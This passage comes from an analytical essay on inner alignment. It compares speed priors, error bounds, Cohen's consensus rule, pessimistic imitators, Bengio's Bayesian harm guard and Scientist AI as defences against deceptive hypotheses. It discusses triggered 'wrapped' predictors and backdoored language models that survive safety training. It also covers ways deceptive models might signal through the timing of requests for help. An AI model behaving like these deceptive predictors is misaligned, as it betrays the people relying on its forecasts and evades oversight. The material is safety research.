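People disagree about how much this shows about ordinary tasks. A circuit whose task is to simulate any program will simulate an agent if someone feeds it one, and Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude tasks with agency built into them. A commenter on the *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argued that the mistake is in what we ask the model to do. Suppose we ask a model what a villain will do, and the villain knows that we will act on the answer. The model can then answer correctly only by giving the villain a way to manipulate us. On this view, Kosoy's example shows that some questions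 are unsafe to ask. But a model that forecasts floods has the same problem if someone who profits from floods can operate the dam, and the model's designers may not know that such a person exists.

### What a penalty on time buys

Minimal circuits exclude only computations that take an extremely large number of steps. For an input of n bits, a lookup table has 2^n entries, so a method that takes many more than 2^n steps needs a larger circuit than the table does. Demski points out that this limit still allows a lot of computation, since textbook AI consists largely of methods for getting useful results on problems that seem to require exponential time. We should therefore expect minimal circuits to use sophisticated algorithms wherever these exist.

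One could choose a harsher penalty. Levin complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log steps(p) : U(p) = x },

with the logarithm to base 2. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. A speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, turns this kind of cost into a weighting of hypotheses, much as the universal prior does with length.

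Suppose the honest flood predictor of 500 bits takes a billion steps to reproduce the records. The base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30, so its total is 530 bits. A 490-bit program that simulates another universe for 10^100 steps has a total of 490 + 332 = 822 bits, so it ranks ahead of the honest predictor on length alone but far behind once running time is counted. The penalty therefore helps against the simulated universes in the malign prior argument, but it has almost no effect on a wrapped predictor. If watching for the trigger adds 10% to the running time, the penalty adds only 0.14 bits to an overhead of 30 bits.

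The penalty is also weak against planners. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the deceptive planner was 45 bits shorter than the honest one because it could have a simpler goal. It would have to run about 35 trillion times as long before the logarithmic penalty cancelled this advantage. Hubinger adds in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) that a deceptive program with memory needs to work out only once what its trainers want, and can then look up the answer in almost no time.

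Demski therefore replaces the logarithm with an adjustable penalty. Let f(t) be the cost in bits of running for t steps. A program that has already run for t steps can get one more bit of output by calculating it in Δ further steps, or by having the bit stored in its code at a cost of 1. Leaving aside the small cost of reading a stored bit, calculation is cheaper when

f(t + Δ) − f(t) < 1.

This means that Δ is less than t for the logarithm and less than 2√t + 1 for a square root.

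| Penalty f(t) | Calculating a bit is cheaper if it takes fewer than | After a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| log t | t steps | 1 billion steps |
| √t | 2√t + 1 steps | About 63,000 steps |
| t/1,000 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |

The same comparison applies to a whole record. Storing n bits adds about n to the total, so a short program that calculates them gives a lower total only if its time penalty f(t) is less than about n. This limits t to about 2^n steps if f is the logarithm and n² if f is the square root. For 100 bits, those limits are about 10^30 and 10,000 steps. Demski calls such a limit a computational ceiling, and suggests that someone who considers cubic-time algorithms dangerous could set a quadratic one.

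### Thinking slowly and cutting corners

Demski has two reasons to doubt that a lower ceiling would help. First, people think with the same brain at every moment, so the computation behind each of their outputs has a fixed maximum, and their total computation grows only in proportion to the number of outputs. Second, any program that keeps producing output needs at least that rate of growth. Suppose a forecaster makes one forecast a minute for ten years, about 5.3 million in all, and takes a million steps for each. The square-root penalty for its running time is about 2.3 million bits, whereas storing all the forecasts would take 5.3 million. So even a quadratic ceiling allows a million steps per forecast, and it allows more the longer the forecaster runs.

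The other reason is that a deceptive program can spread a long calculation over many forecasts. Suppose its false forecast depends on a calculation that takes a trillion steps, such as recovering a password from a scrambled version. Spreading this work over ten years adds about 190,000 steps to each forecast, or 19%. The logarithmic penalty adds only a quarter of a bit for these steps. With the square-root penalty, the total rises to about 2.5 million bits, still well below the number needed to store the forecasts.

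The square-root penalty does, however, make this program score about 209,000 bits worse than an otherwise identical honest one. A steep penalty could therefore work against slow calculations that the ceiling allows, provided the learner counts all the steps. But when designers choose a program, they can count only the steps it has taken so far, so a program that starts the long calculation after deployment isn't penalized for it beforehand.

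Steep penalties on running time also favour programs that skip computation they didn't need in training. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of perfect spheres bouncing in a box. If each sphere meets only its close neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only for collisions between those neighbours, so its predictions fail once the spheres mix. A simplicity prior would favour one general rule for any two spheres, which is shorter but slower.

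A running-time penalty can also favour a deceptive flood forecaster. Suppose that an honest program spends 1,000 of its million steps checking whether the dam upstream has failed, which hasn't happened in the ten years of data. Deleting the check doesn't change any past forecast. Under the square-root penalty, which put the password program 209,000 bits behind, the deletion saves about 1,150 bits, plus the length of the deleted code. If the dam later fails and the shortened program forecasts "no flood", it was a deceptive hypothesis in the behavioural sense, even though it has no goals, planning or trigger code.

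Hubinger replies in defence of speed priors that varied enough training data would include some distant collisions. For the dam, this would mean records that include a dam failure, or a good simulation of one. He also argues that a penalty on circuit size would still produce rules that work at new positions within a region. Demski mentions that some people also worry that time limits make matters worse, by favouring programs that use goals to decide what to compute over programs that simply simulate physics. Demski doesn't think anyone knows enough to say which way the effect goes.

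### Which speed to penalise

Results for one measure of speed don't carry over to another. Hubinger's essay describes several kinds of speed prior. Some penalise a circuit's size or depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output), and others penalise a program's average or maximum running time combined with its length. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* lists ways to estimate such quantities for a trained model, such as averaging the number of activations over many instances of a task. A patternless table for 20-bit inputs does badly under a penalty on size, but a penalty on depth alone favours it because it needs only a few dozen layers.

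A prior over programs can't penalise only running time, because the programs' weights would not have a finite sum. It also needs a penalty on length, which means choosing how to trade one off against the other. Circuit size avoids this choice because the number of gates is itself a kind of description length. In a circuit of 1,000 gates, each gate takes about 24 bits to describe (10 for each of its two inputs and 4 for its type), so the whole circuit takes about 24,000 bits. Hubinger sees no particular reason why the balance circuit size strikes between length and running time should exclude deception, and no strong reason why it shouldn't.

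The trade-off also matters for the question-answering systems in which a translator competes with an imitator of human answers. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" expressed some hope that a penalty on computation would favour the translator, because the imitator has to simulate a person's reasoning to answer even one question. In Christiano's illustration, the translator is 9,000 bits longer. With a logarithmic penalty, the imitator would lose only if it ran 2^9,000 times as long, so only a much steeper penalty could help. Hubinger objects that a steep enough penalty produces a table that memorises everything, while under a milder one length still decides the outcome, so a long enough translator loses. Overall, Hubinger expects some preference for speed to make systems safer, but perhaps also less capable.

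### Passing the preference on

Even if minimal circuits were safe when they solved a task directly, Hubinger's reduction would leave open whether the programs they find by searching are safe. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and asks what kind of objective would make a circuit's inner search prefer minimal circuits too.

Carauleanu suggests that ordinary training might lead an inner search to find faster programs if developers penalise the running time of the whole model, because that penalty includes the time spent running the program the search finds. The pressure is weak when the search tries a million candidates and runs the chosen one once, because that run is then a tiny part of the total time.

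Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing answer to the original question, but didn't give up on penalising computation. If designers had a safe search method that worked as well as unsafe ones, people who understood why it was better could help them judge a model's forecasts. When safe and unsafe searches led to different forecasts, these people would trust the forecast from the safe search, so training would reward the model for using that method internally. Christiano thought it totally unclear whether a preference for speed could work like this.

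One could also require each gate to send its output to only one place, which makes the circuit a tree. Every part of a minimal tree is itself minimal, because otherwise one could shrink the whole tree by swapping in a smaller part that computes the same thing. But a part that computes a deceptive policy can be the smallest tree for that policy. Trees are also very wasteful, because they must recalculate a result each time they use it. If 30 successive stages each use the previous result twice, the tree needs 2^30 copies, or about a billion, of the gates that produced the first result.

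## What can be guaranteed without a proven gap?

We can prove that a learner will seldom be wrong without proving that deceptive programs are longer than honest ones. Two well-known results of this kind use description length. One limits the error rate of every short program that fits a random sample, and the other limits the total error of Solomonoff's learner.

### Limits on average error

Suppose designers draw m cases at random and keep only the programs that get all of them right. A program that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases passes this test with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). In a self-delimiting language, at most 2^L programs have L bits or fewer. The chance that any of them has an error rate above ε and still passes is therefore at most 2^L × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

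ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The Occam bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program of at most L bits that fits a sample of n cases has an error rate of at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n on further cases from the same source. For programs of up to a million bits, 100 million cases and a δ of one in a million, the numerator is about 693,147 + 14, so the error rate is at most about 0.7%.

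The bound covers deceptive programs along with all the others, and the designers don't need to know what is inside them. But an error rate of 0.7% would allow almost 700,000 mistakes in the next 100 million cases. For the bound to allow no more than one expected error in ten years of daily forecasts, the designers of the 500-bit flood forecaster would need about 1.3 million random days, or 3,600 years of records, and the one error could still fall on the day of the flood.

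The proof also assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from the same source, which isn't true of days on a river. The wrapped predictor triggered by three floods in a row goes wrong in a situation that the records don't contain.

Solomonoff's bound doesn't need random samples. It assumes only that some computable process μ, which may involve chance, generates the observations. Since μ is one of the hypotheses in Solomonoff's mixture ξ, the mixture gives every record at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. On average, then, the mixture can never fall more than K(μ) bits behind μ in total, however long the record. Converting bits into squared errors gives

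sum over all days of E[(ξ_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

where ξ_t and μ_t are the probabilities of a flood on day t according to the mixture and the true process, and E is the average over the records that μ could produce.

If K(μ) is 500 bits, the infinite sum of errors is at most 173, so the forecasts must become accurate in the long run. But a completely confident false forecast adds only 1 to the sum, so the bound allows 173 of them.

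In the comments on Wyeth's post about the malign prior, one commenter preferred a computable version of Solomonoff's learner that gives equal weight to all programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its guarantee is similar to that of the original: it never does more than K(P) bits worse than any program P within those limits. A second commenter asked how anyone could know that the winning program had no goals of its own, and the first pointed to the error bound. The second replied that programs with goals also predict very well on average, so they easily satisfy the bound and can delay a false prediction indefinitely, and asked why the bound would exclude them. The first only repeated that the bound limits the total expected error, which doesn't meet the objection, because a deceptive program may need only one error.

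### What more data buys

As noted earlier, if the true sequence is computable, enough data will rule out every deceptive program of up to 500 bits. The same is true for any length L. Let T(L) be the last day on which a program of at most L bits makes its first error. After that day, every deceptive hypothesis that still fits has more than L bits, while the honest predictor remains at 500 bits, so enough data can make the gap arbitrarily large.

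No computable schedule gives an upper limit on T(L). For example, 10^L days are not always enough. Adding the instruction "on day 10^600 + 1, forecast the opposite" to the 500-bit honest predictor might take only 60 bits, because the number 600 is short. The resulting 560-bit program survives for 10^600 days, although under this schedule every deceptive program of up to 600 bits should have failed by then. The same construction works against any other computable schedule f. The day after f(L) can be specified with a program for f and about 2 log L bits for the number L, which for large L leaves more than enough of the L bits for the predictor.

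*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* expresses this with the busy beaver function. If a learner starts with all programs of up to L bits, one of which is correct, the best general bound on how long it takes to settle on that one is on the order of the busy beaver value for L. Demski calls this far worse than needing an exponential amount of data.

In their paper on wrapped planners, Cohen and colleagues also explain why simple triggers run out so slowly. The event "the record is now T steps long" first happens at step T and takes about K(T) bits to describe. So at any time t, some event that hasn't happened yet is about as simple as the simplest number that is at least t. That number's complexity is m(t), the extremely slow-growing function from the earlier discussion of dates as triggers.

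A wrapped predictor can use this event as its trigger, so t days of data create a gap of at most this slowly growing quantity plus a constant. A million times more data might add only a few bits. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that first happened to you last month with the simplest thing that first happened to you in your second month of life. They also mention that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

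### The consensus rule

A learner can avoid relying on any single hypothesis instead of waiting for the deceptive ones to fail. Under the consensus rule, it acts only when its leading hypotheses agree and otherwise asks for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses a version of this rule for a learner that imitates a person, called the demonstrator. The learner is never reset, so an early mistake can change everything that follows.

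Each hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator that gives a probability to every possible action. The learner starts with prior weights and updates them each time the demonstrator acts. It then forms a top set, using a threshold α between 0 and 1. A model belongs to the top set if

its weight ≥ α × (the total weight of all models at least as heavy, including itself).

The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to act.

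Suppose the learner imitates a hydrologist who decides each day whether to issue a flood warning. The three models in the top set assign a warning probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The learner issues a warning with probability 0.3, stays silent with probability 0.1, and asks the hydrologist with probability 0.6.

As long as the true model is in the top set, the learner never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the hydrologist would. A deceptive model can make the learner ask the hydrologist more often, but it can't make the learner do something the hydrologist would never do. The hydrologist also acts when asked, so an action's total probability can be higher than if the hydrologist were acting alone, but at most twice as high on any one day.

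The guarantee depends on keeping the true model in the top set. If its prior weight is w, the probability that it always stays there is at least

1 − α/w.

This holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. When the data come from the true model, the expected value of 1 divided by that model's weight never rises. This ratio starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. As long as the ratio stays below 1/α, the model's weight is above α, which is enough to put it in the top set because all the weights add up to 1.

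The learner also has to stop asking at some point, or it would be useless. Let θ_t be the probability that it asks at step t, and |A| the number of possible actions. Then Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[sum of θ_t³] ≤ |A| × α^−3 × (24/w + 12).

The sum of the cubes is finite, so the probability of asking must tend to zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, if the learner asked with probability 1/√t, the cubes would have a finite sum, but it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop asking.

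The bound is also extremely loose. In a toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and the learner has 531,441 models of how the agent chooses. With α at 10^−14, the learner asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that called for a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs. With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50.

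A further theorem shows that events which would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. It has the same loose constants, so for the travel agency it constrains an event over the whole run only if the agent alone would cause it with a probability below roughly e^(−6 × 10^19). The theorem is most clearly useful for things that the demonstrator would never do.

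### The price of short deceptive models

The consensus rule can be used even if deceptive models are shorter than the true one, but the designers need to know how much shorter they might be. Suppose that, after some training, only the true model and one deceptive model still fit, and the deceptive one is g bits shorter. The true model then has 1/(2^g + 1) of the weight, and it is in the top set only if α is no larger than that.

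| Deceptive model shorter by | Largest α that keeps the true model |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1/2 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,025 |
| 45 bits | About 1 in 35 trillion |

If there are N such deceptive models, α must be roughly N times smaller still. For the guarantee to hold with 99% probability, α must be smaller by a further factor of 100. If α is lowered in proportion to w, the limit on the number of questions grows like 1/w⁴, so each extra bit, which halves w, multiplies that limit by about 16.

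If the designers allow for 10 bits and the true figure is 45, the true model drops out of the top set. The deceptive model then acts alone, so the learner doesn't ask for help when the trigger comes. The designers therefore still need a lower bound on the complexity gap. This bound can be negative, but it is the same kind of claim as the original certificate, and nobody knows how to prove it either.

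Cohen and colleagues suggest that the learner could first watch the demonstrator to raise the weight of the true model. This reduces the relative weight of models that make ordinary mistakes, but a deceptive model makes no mistakes before its trigger, so its weight relative to the true model stays the same.

Michael Cohen announced the result in February 2021 in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. One commenter described a case in which any such rule has to ask many questions. There are N models, one of them correct, and N decisions. On each decision a different deceptive model departs from the correct action, except on one decision, when all of them do. The learner can't tell which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask every time. If each model starts with equal weight w, the learner asks about 1/w questions.

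Another commenter sketched a rule that does much better than the published bound when people behave predictably. Suppose the true model has a weight of at least w, and all the deceptive models together have a weight of at most b. For a yes-or-no decision, the learner adds up the weight on each side. It answers if one side leads by more than b, or if nobody is on the other side, and otherwise it asks. A lead of more than b can't be due to the deceptive models alone. The number of questions is then roughly

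log(1/b) + b/w.

While the total weight is well above b, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the learner asks, so each answer removes about half of the total. After that, each answer removes at least one model with a weight of w or more. If w is 2^−500 and b is 2^−490, the learner asks about 1,500 questions. But a reply to the sketch put significant probability on b/w being 2^100 or more, which would mean about 10^30 questions. Cohen had argued that treacherous models would often pick the same important moments, so one question would expose many of them.

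### Five objections

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* makes five objections to the consensus rule, and Cohen answered them in the comments. The simplest objection is that consulting a hundred models takes a hundred times as long as consulting one. Cohen replied that an ideal learner has to compare many hypotheses anyway to find the best one, so keeping the runners-up adds little computation. Demski answered that deep learning trains a single model. The only runners-up are earlier versions of that model, which are worse and would probably share its faults.

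Demski expects that if one trained a hundred separate models, they would be safe or unsafe together. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing a safe model, the chance that all hundred were unsafe would be about 1 in 38,000. If the runs always turned out alike, that chance would be 90%. Cohen, who doesn't propose repeating the same training, thinks that any generally intelligent system has to produce diverse hypotheses internally. Learning how to extract them is, in his view, a research problem for which the theorem gives a target.

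The objection about realism is that the learner may have no exactly correct model. Demski imagines a learner imitating a person, Sally. An honest model happens to be right about her opinions on flowers, and a deceptive one is right about her opinions on butter. If butter then becomes important to Sally, the honest model loses weight and may drop out of the top set. Cohen replied that there should be both honest and deceptive models that are right about each topic, so the result still depends on their relative weights, and that a capable learner could combine what the two models get right. Demski pointed out that if no model is exactly right, the top models may keep changing places forever, with no limit on how far the best honest one falls. The published theorem does not cover this case, and Cohen and colleagues concede in the paper that assuming an exactly correct model is often unrealistic.

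A fourth objection, which Demski regards as decisive, is that deceptive models can still influence when the learner asks for help, and asking is itself an action. For example, a self-driving car might hand control to its driver in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Cohen answered that if a person taking over at that moment would crash, a learner that imitates people taking over at such moments would crash too, whether or not it asked for help. The car could also warn the driver a few seconds in advance.

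Cohen answers more generally that a deceptive model can force a question only once, because the demonstrator's answer then eliminates it. By choosing one moment out of a million, the model can convey at most 20 bits, and Cohen doubts that such a short message could do great harm. Demski thinks that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any channel. The 20-bit limit is reassuring if there are only a few deceptive models, but a thousand of them could coordinate the timing of their questions to convey about 11,400 bits. Cohen notes, though, that any model outside the plan could disrupt the message.

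The mathematics doesn't settle this dispute, because the theorem about unlikely events assumes that an action has the same effects whoever chose it, which is false if asking for help changes what happens next.

The last objection is the slow convergence described above. Designers can't keep the learner somewhere safe until it stops asking questions, because nobody can calculate when that will be. Cohen accepts that someone must remain available, but considers this a small burden, since one person could answer questions from many copies of the system. In another comment on the prospectus, a researcher who favours a version of the rule would use it only for a first system that helps design the next one, and not for tasks like driving.

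### A stricter penalty for reinforcement learning

The same minimum can repair the KL penalty for straying from an imitator of trusted people, the safeguard that wrapped planners defeat. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns it.

Suppose three equally weighted models assign probabilities of 0.5%, 0.1% and zero to a trusted operator pressing a particular button. An ordinary imitator averages these to get 0.2%, so an agent that is certain to press the button incurs a penalty of about 9 bits. The pessimistic imitator assigns the action a probability of zero, so the penalty is infinite.

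The proof takes one line. If the top set contains the true model μ, the pessimistic imitator ν never gives an action a higher probability than μ does, so for every policy π

KL(π, ν) ≥ KL(π, μ).

Any agent that stays within its budget relative to the imitator therefore stays within the same budget relative to the trusted people. The wrapped planners may still be in the top set, but they can no longer make an action use only a little of the budget.

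As with the consensus rule, α has to be small compared with the true model's weight. When the models disagree, the agent may have no acceptable action and have to stop or ask for help. Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. They also expect the penalty to reduce a superhuman agent's performance somewhat.

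### Bounding the probability of harm

A guard that blocks dangerous actions doesn't have to imitate anyone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One unknown member is right. If every theory is equally plausible, the highest estimate of harm on the committee is certain to be at least as high as the correct one. When some theories are more plausible than others, the guard can look for a theory that is both plausible and alarming, by choosing the one for which

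(weight of the theory) × (probability of harm according to the theory)

is largest. It then uses that theory's estimate.

Suppose a dam operator's software proposes to open a gate, and three theories with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 give the probability of harm as 0.1%, 20% and 90%. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.0009, 0.018 and 0.009. The second product is the largest, so the guard uses the second theory's 20%. A guard that took the weighted average of the three would get 2.8% and, with a limit of 5%, would let the gate open.

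Bengio and colleagues prove that if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the true theory has some prior weight, then from some point on, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't determine when that point comes. Before then, the guard can be wrong, as it would be in the example if the third theory were true.

The theorem also assumes that no two theories give the same distribution of observations, which excludes a theory that predicts every gauge reading correctly and is wrong only about the harm. It assumes that every observation comes from the same distribution, which excludes a theory that changes its predictions on a certain date. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat dependent data separately, and in that case the true theory is not guaranteed to dominate.

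A simple calculation shows what short deceptive theories cost such a guard. If the true theory has a share p of the total weight, the averaged probability of harm is at least p times the true probability, so

true probability of harm ≤ averaged probability / p.

Suppose only two theories are left, and the deceptive one is ten bits shorter than the true one. The true theory's probability, p, is then 1/1,025. To keep the true risk below 0.1%, the guard must block any action with an averaged risk above about one in a million. If the difference is 45 bits, the limit falls to about 3 in 10^17, and the guard would probably block everything.

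This work led to Scientist AI, a design proposed by Yoshua Bengio and others in 2025. It uses a predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian learner's beliefs about statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish facts from people's claims, so "the mayor said the dam is safe" counts as evidence about the mayor as well as the dam. Developers never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers. A guard uses the predictor to estimate the harm each answer might cause, and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high.

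*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The proof groups possible predictors by how far they are from the correct Bayesian beliefs. It assumes that dangerous predictors are rare within each group before training, because causing harm would take coordinated underestimates on many questions, and that training doesn't happen to favour the dangerous ones by much. Under these assumptions, the probability is small.

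The assumption that dangerous predictors are rare largely takes the place of a complexity gap. If a harmful plan needs 100 false answers and each is an independent accident with a probability of one half, the combination has a probability of 2^−100. But a predictor might follow a single rule, such as "understate the risk whenever the question is about this dam". If that rule takes 30 bits and the starting distribution favours short programs, the same 100 answers have a probability nearer 2^−30. The wrapped planners are an extreme example, in which a short piece of code produces many coordinated actions. Whether dangerous predictors are rare therefore depends on how much probability the starting distribution gives to such rules.

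The guarantee is also relative to the correct Bayesian beliefs, which may still be mistaken. If those beliefs give a lot of weight to a deceptive hypothesis, a predictor that reproduces them perfectly will repeat that hypothesis's false forecast. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes due to insufficient data, as well as deliberate misuse. They state what the system that separates facts from claims must achieve, but give no algorithm for it.

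Each of these results needs another assumption where a certificate would have needed a gap.

| Guarantee | Assumption in place of the gap | How it could fail for the river |
|---|---|---|
| Occam bound | Future cases come from the same source as the sample, and rare errors are tolerable | The one error is the day of the flood |
| Solomonoff's bound | A computable process generates the data, and a limited total error is tolerable | A shorter deceptive program controls one forecast |
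| More data | Nothing disastrous happens before the last short deceptive program fails | The trigger comes first |
| Consensus rule | The true model is in the class, with a known minimum share of the weight, and asking is harmless | A question reaches the hydrologist at the worst moment |
| Pessimistic imitator | As above, and the trusted people never do the harmful thing | An operator in the training data once opened the gates by mistake |
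| Cautious theory of harm | The true theory has prior weight, and the data are already sufficient | The guard approves a gate opening too early |
| Scientist AI predictor | Dangerous predictors are rare at the start, and training doesn't seek them out | One short rule understates every risk at the dam |

### Arguments that fall short of proof

One could also use the best available estimate instead of a proof, as mathematicians often do informally. For example, the probability argument that the Antihydra machine runs forever treats a sequence of odd and even numbers as if it came from coin tosses. This assumption is unproven, but nobody has found a pattern that would make it wrong.

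In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed a systematic version of such reasoning, which they call heuristic argument. The method treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, and then revises the estimate. If two flood alarms each fail 1% of the time, the first estimate is that both fail at once 0.01% of the time. If someone then notices that they share a battery, the estimate goes up. A new argument can overturn a heuristic estimate but not a valid proof.

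Such an estimate could reveal a trigger that random tests would almost certainly miss. Suppose a program forecasts falsely only when 60 independent conditions hold, each of which holds half the time. A billion random tests would have about a one in a billion chance of finding a false forecast. Someone who could read the program's structure might multiply the 60 probabilities and conclude that it fails about once in 10^18 cases. This requires an explanation of how the program works and a reliable procedure for turning explanations into estimates. Christiano and his co-authors described what such a procedure should do, but they didn't have one that worked in general.

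Instead of a gap, this method relies on the assumption that people have noticed the connections that matter. It can go badly wrong when applied directly to description length. There are at most 2^530 programs of up to 530 bits, and ten years of daily records contain about 3,650 symbols. If each program's output were a series of coin tosses, the expected number of programs matching the records would be 2^530 × 2^−3,650, or 2^−3,120. On this estimate, no program that short would fit, deceptive or honest. But the 500-bit honest predictor shows that the river has a pattern, and the 530-bit wrapped copy shows that a deceptive program can use the same pattern. Once someone points this out, the estimate rises from practically zero to at least one. It would not rise for a 490-bit deceptive program built on a principle nobody had thought of.

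## Do these results apply to trained neural networks?

Developers of modern AI systems choose a neural network, a large formula with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and train it by changing these numbers little by little to improve its score. They do not search through programs for a short one that fits. The theorems about description length assume that every program is a candidate and that each extra bit of length halves a candidate's weight. Neither assumption holds for a network, so some of the earlier obstacles disappear and others change.

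A network of fixed size can compute only finitely many functions. With 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each, there are 2^8,000 possible settings, and each one gives its answer after the same number of steps. Because every setting halts, Chaitin's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about all of them. For a finite set of inputs, a complete record of every setting's outputs would be such a proof, but as with time-bounded complexity, nobody could finish writing it. A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back is closer to a general-purpose computer, but a cap on the length of the text keeps the number of cases finite.

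Wrapping an honest predictor also works differently in a neural network. You can always add an "if" statement and a harmful rule to a program, but a network has to fit both into its existing parameters. Large networks seem to have room for them. In 2024, Hubinger and others trained language models to misbehave whenever a certain cue appeared, and later safety training failed to remove this behaviour from the large models.

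### The network's own prior

In the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Hubinger argued that a proof about short programs might not help with neural networks at all. Even if every deceptive program were longer than an honest one, the inductive biases of network training could still favour deceptive models. Hubinger wasn't sure that the question about programs had much connection to the one about networks. On this view, the practical task is to find a training process for which the known arguments for deception fail, though Hubinger granted that this might not be enough.

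Demski answered that if the universal prior were safe and networks were not, this would be a strong reason to stop using networks and approximate the universal prior more directly, but conceded that this would mean "giving up a lot", since networks are what works. Proving such a difference in safety would give developers a safe target, but no assurance about the systems they already have.

One difficulty is that nobody can write down a trained network's prior the way one can write 2^−n. Demski points out elsewhere in the discussion that developers stop training early, or switch off random parts of the network while it learns, because these tricks work, not because they optimise a defined quantity. The network's design, its random starting point and the search together determine what training favours.

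For small networks, researchers can measure part of this. A flood forecaster with seven yes-or-no inputs, such as whether it rained yesterday, has 128 possible situations to cover, so there are 2^128 possible forecasting functions. Random parameters produce some very simple functions again and again, whereas if every function were equally likely, none would turn up twice in practice. Chris Mingard and colleagues studied functions of this size in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) and found that, as complexity increases, the probability of each function falls about as fast as the number of functions rises. They also found that this preference for simplicity, combined with the data, predicts well which functions ordinary training finds.

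This resembles the universal prior, but the resemblance has limits. The complexities are estimates from compression, so they are upper bounds on the length of the shortest description, up to a constant. The theory behind the measurements also rules out common complex functions but allows simple functions to be rare. For example, a program of a few lines can check whether an odd number of inputs are "yes", however many inputs there are, yet this function is very hard for networks to learn when there are many.

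### Simple in what sense?

The claim that training favours simple models can mean different things. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "re-writing simplicity", which depends on the length of the code needed to rewrite a network's algorithm in a language such as Python, from "parameter simplicity", which depends on the number of parameters the network uses to carry out the algorithm. Carlsmith also warns against calling a function simple merely because training favours it, since "training favours simple functions" would then be true by definition.

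Re-writing simplicity is close to Kolmogorov complexity, so it is also uncomputable and depends on the choice of language. Parameter simplicity avoids the translation into Python and measures a resource that training has to allocate, but there is no agreed way to count the parameters that a given behaviour uses. It also depends on the network's design, just as re-writing simplicity depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires a machine that can run a compiler for any other machine, and a fixed network can't.

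The change of measure weakens the malign prior argument most. That argument needs a program that can simulate a whole universe without a penalty for the computation, but a network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. Matolcsi's version doesn't need such a program. It concerns a capable forecaster that believes it is probably in a simulation, and a network could come to represent that belief.

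The wrapping argument applies to trained networks in a weaker form. If a network already computes something that can serve as a trigger, such as the date, a deceptive variant needs few additional parameters, but no theorem bounds that number by a constant.

Whether the argument from simple goals matters for trained networks depends on how strongly training favors saving each bit or parameter, and nobody has measured this for large models. Carlsmith expects the savings to be small, because a capable network already represents many possible goals in its model of the world and needs only to point to one. Choosing one of a million concepts takes about 20 bits, a tiny fraction of the billions of bits in the parameters. Under the universal prior, however, saving 20 bits makes a hypothesis about a million times more probable, no matter how long the rest of the program is.

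### The dispute over counting

Another argument for expecting deception does not depend on description length. Almost any long-term goal can lead a model to behave well in training, so a process that picked roughly at random among the models that score well would probably pick a deceptive one.

In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning would prove that networks can't learn anything. Suppose the flood forecaster's records cover 100 of the 128 situations. Then 2^28 functions, about 268 million, fit the records perfectly. Only 407 of these are right in at least 26 of the remaining 28 situations, so a function chosen at random would almost certainly forecast badly. Yet real networks often do well on cases they have never seen. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the possibilities is uninformative until we know which of them training tends to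 produce.

Hubinger replied that they should have counted programs instead, for example by feeding random bits to a universal machine. Functions with short programs then come up most often, and the argument predicts that learning works. Belrose answered that this builds in a preference for short programs instead of treating all possibilities alike, and that results about universal machines have no clear bearing on networks. Belrose might agree that Solomonoff's prior leads to deception, but takes this as a reason not to use it as a model of deep learning.

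Hubinger defended the formalism as a guard against mistakes in applying a counting argument, not as strong evidence for deception. Another participant thought the symbols did harm by making informal guesses look more rigorous than they were. As evidence, Hubinger preferred the experiments with hidden cues, in which deceptive reasoning survived safety training. The critic replied that the researchers had trained that reasoning in on purpose, so its persistence is weak evidence about whether such reasoning would arise in other ways, or last if it did. That seems right, although the experiments do count against the hope that training automatically removes whatever is unnecessary.

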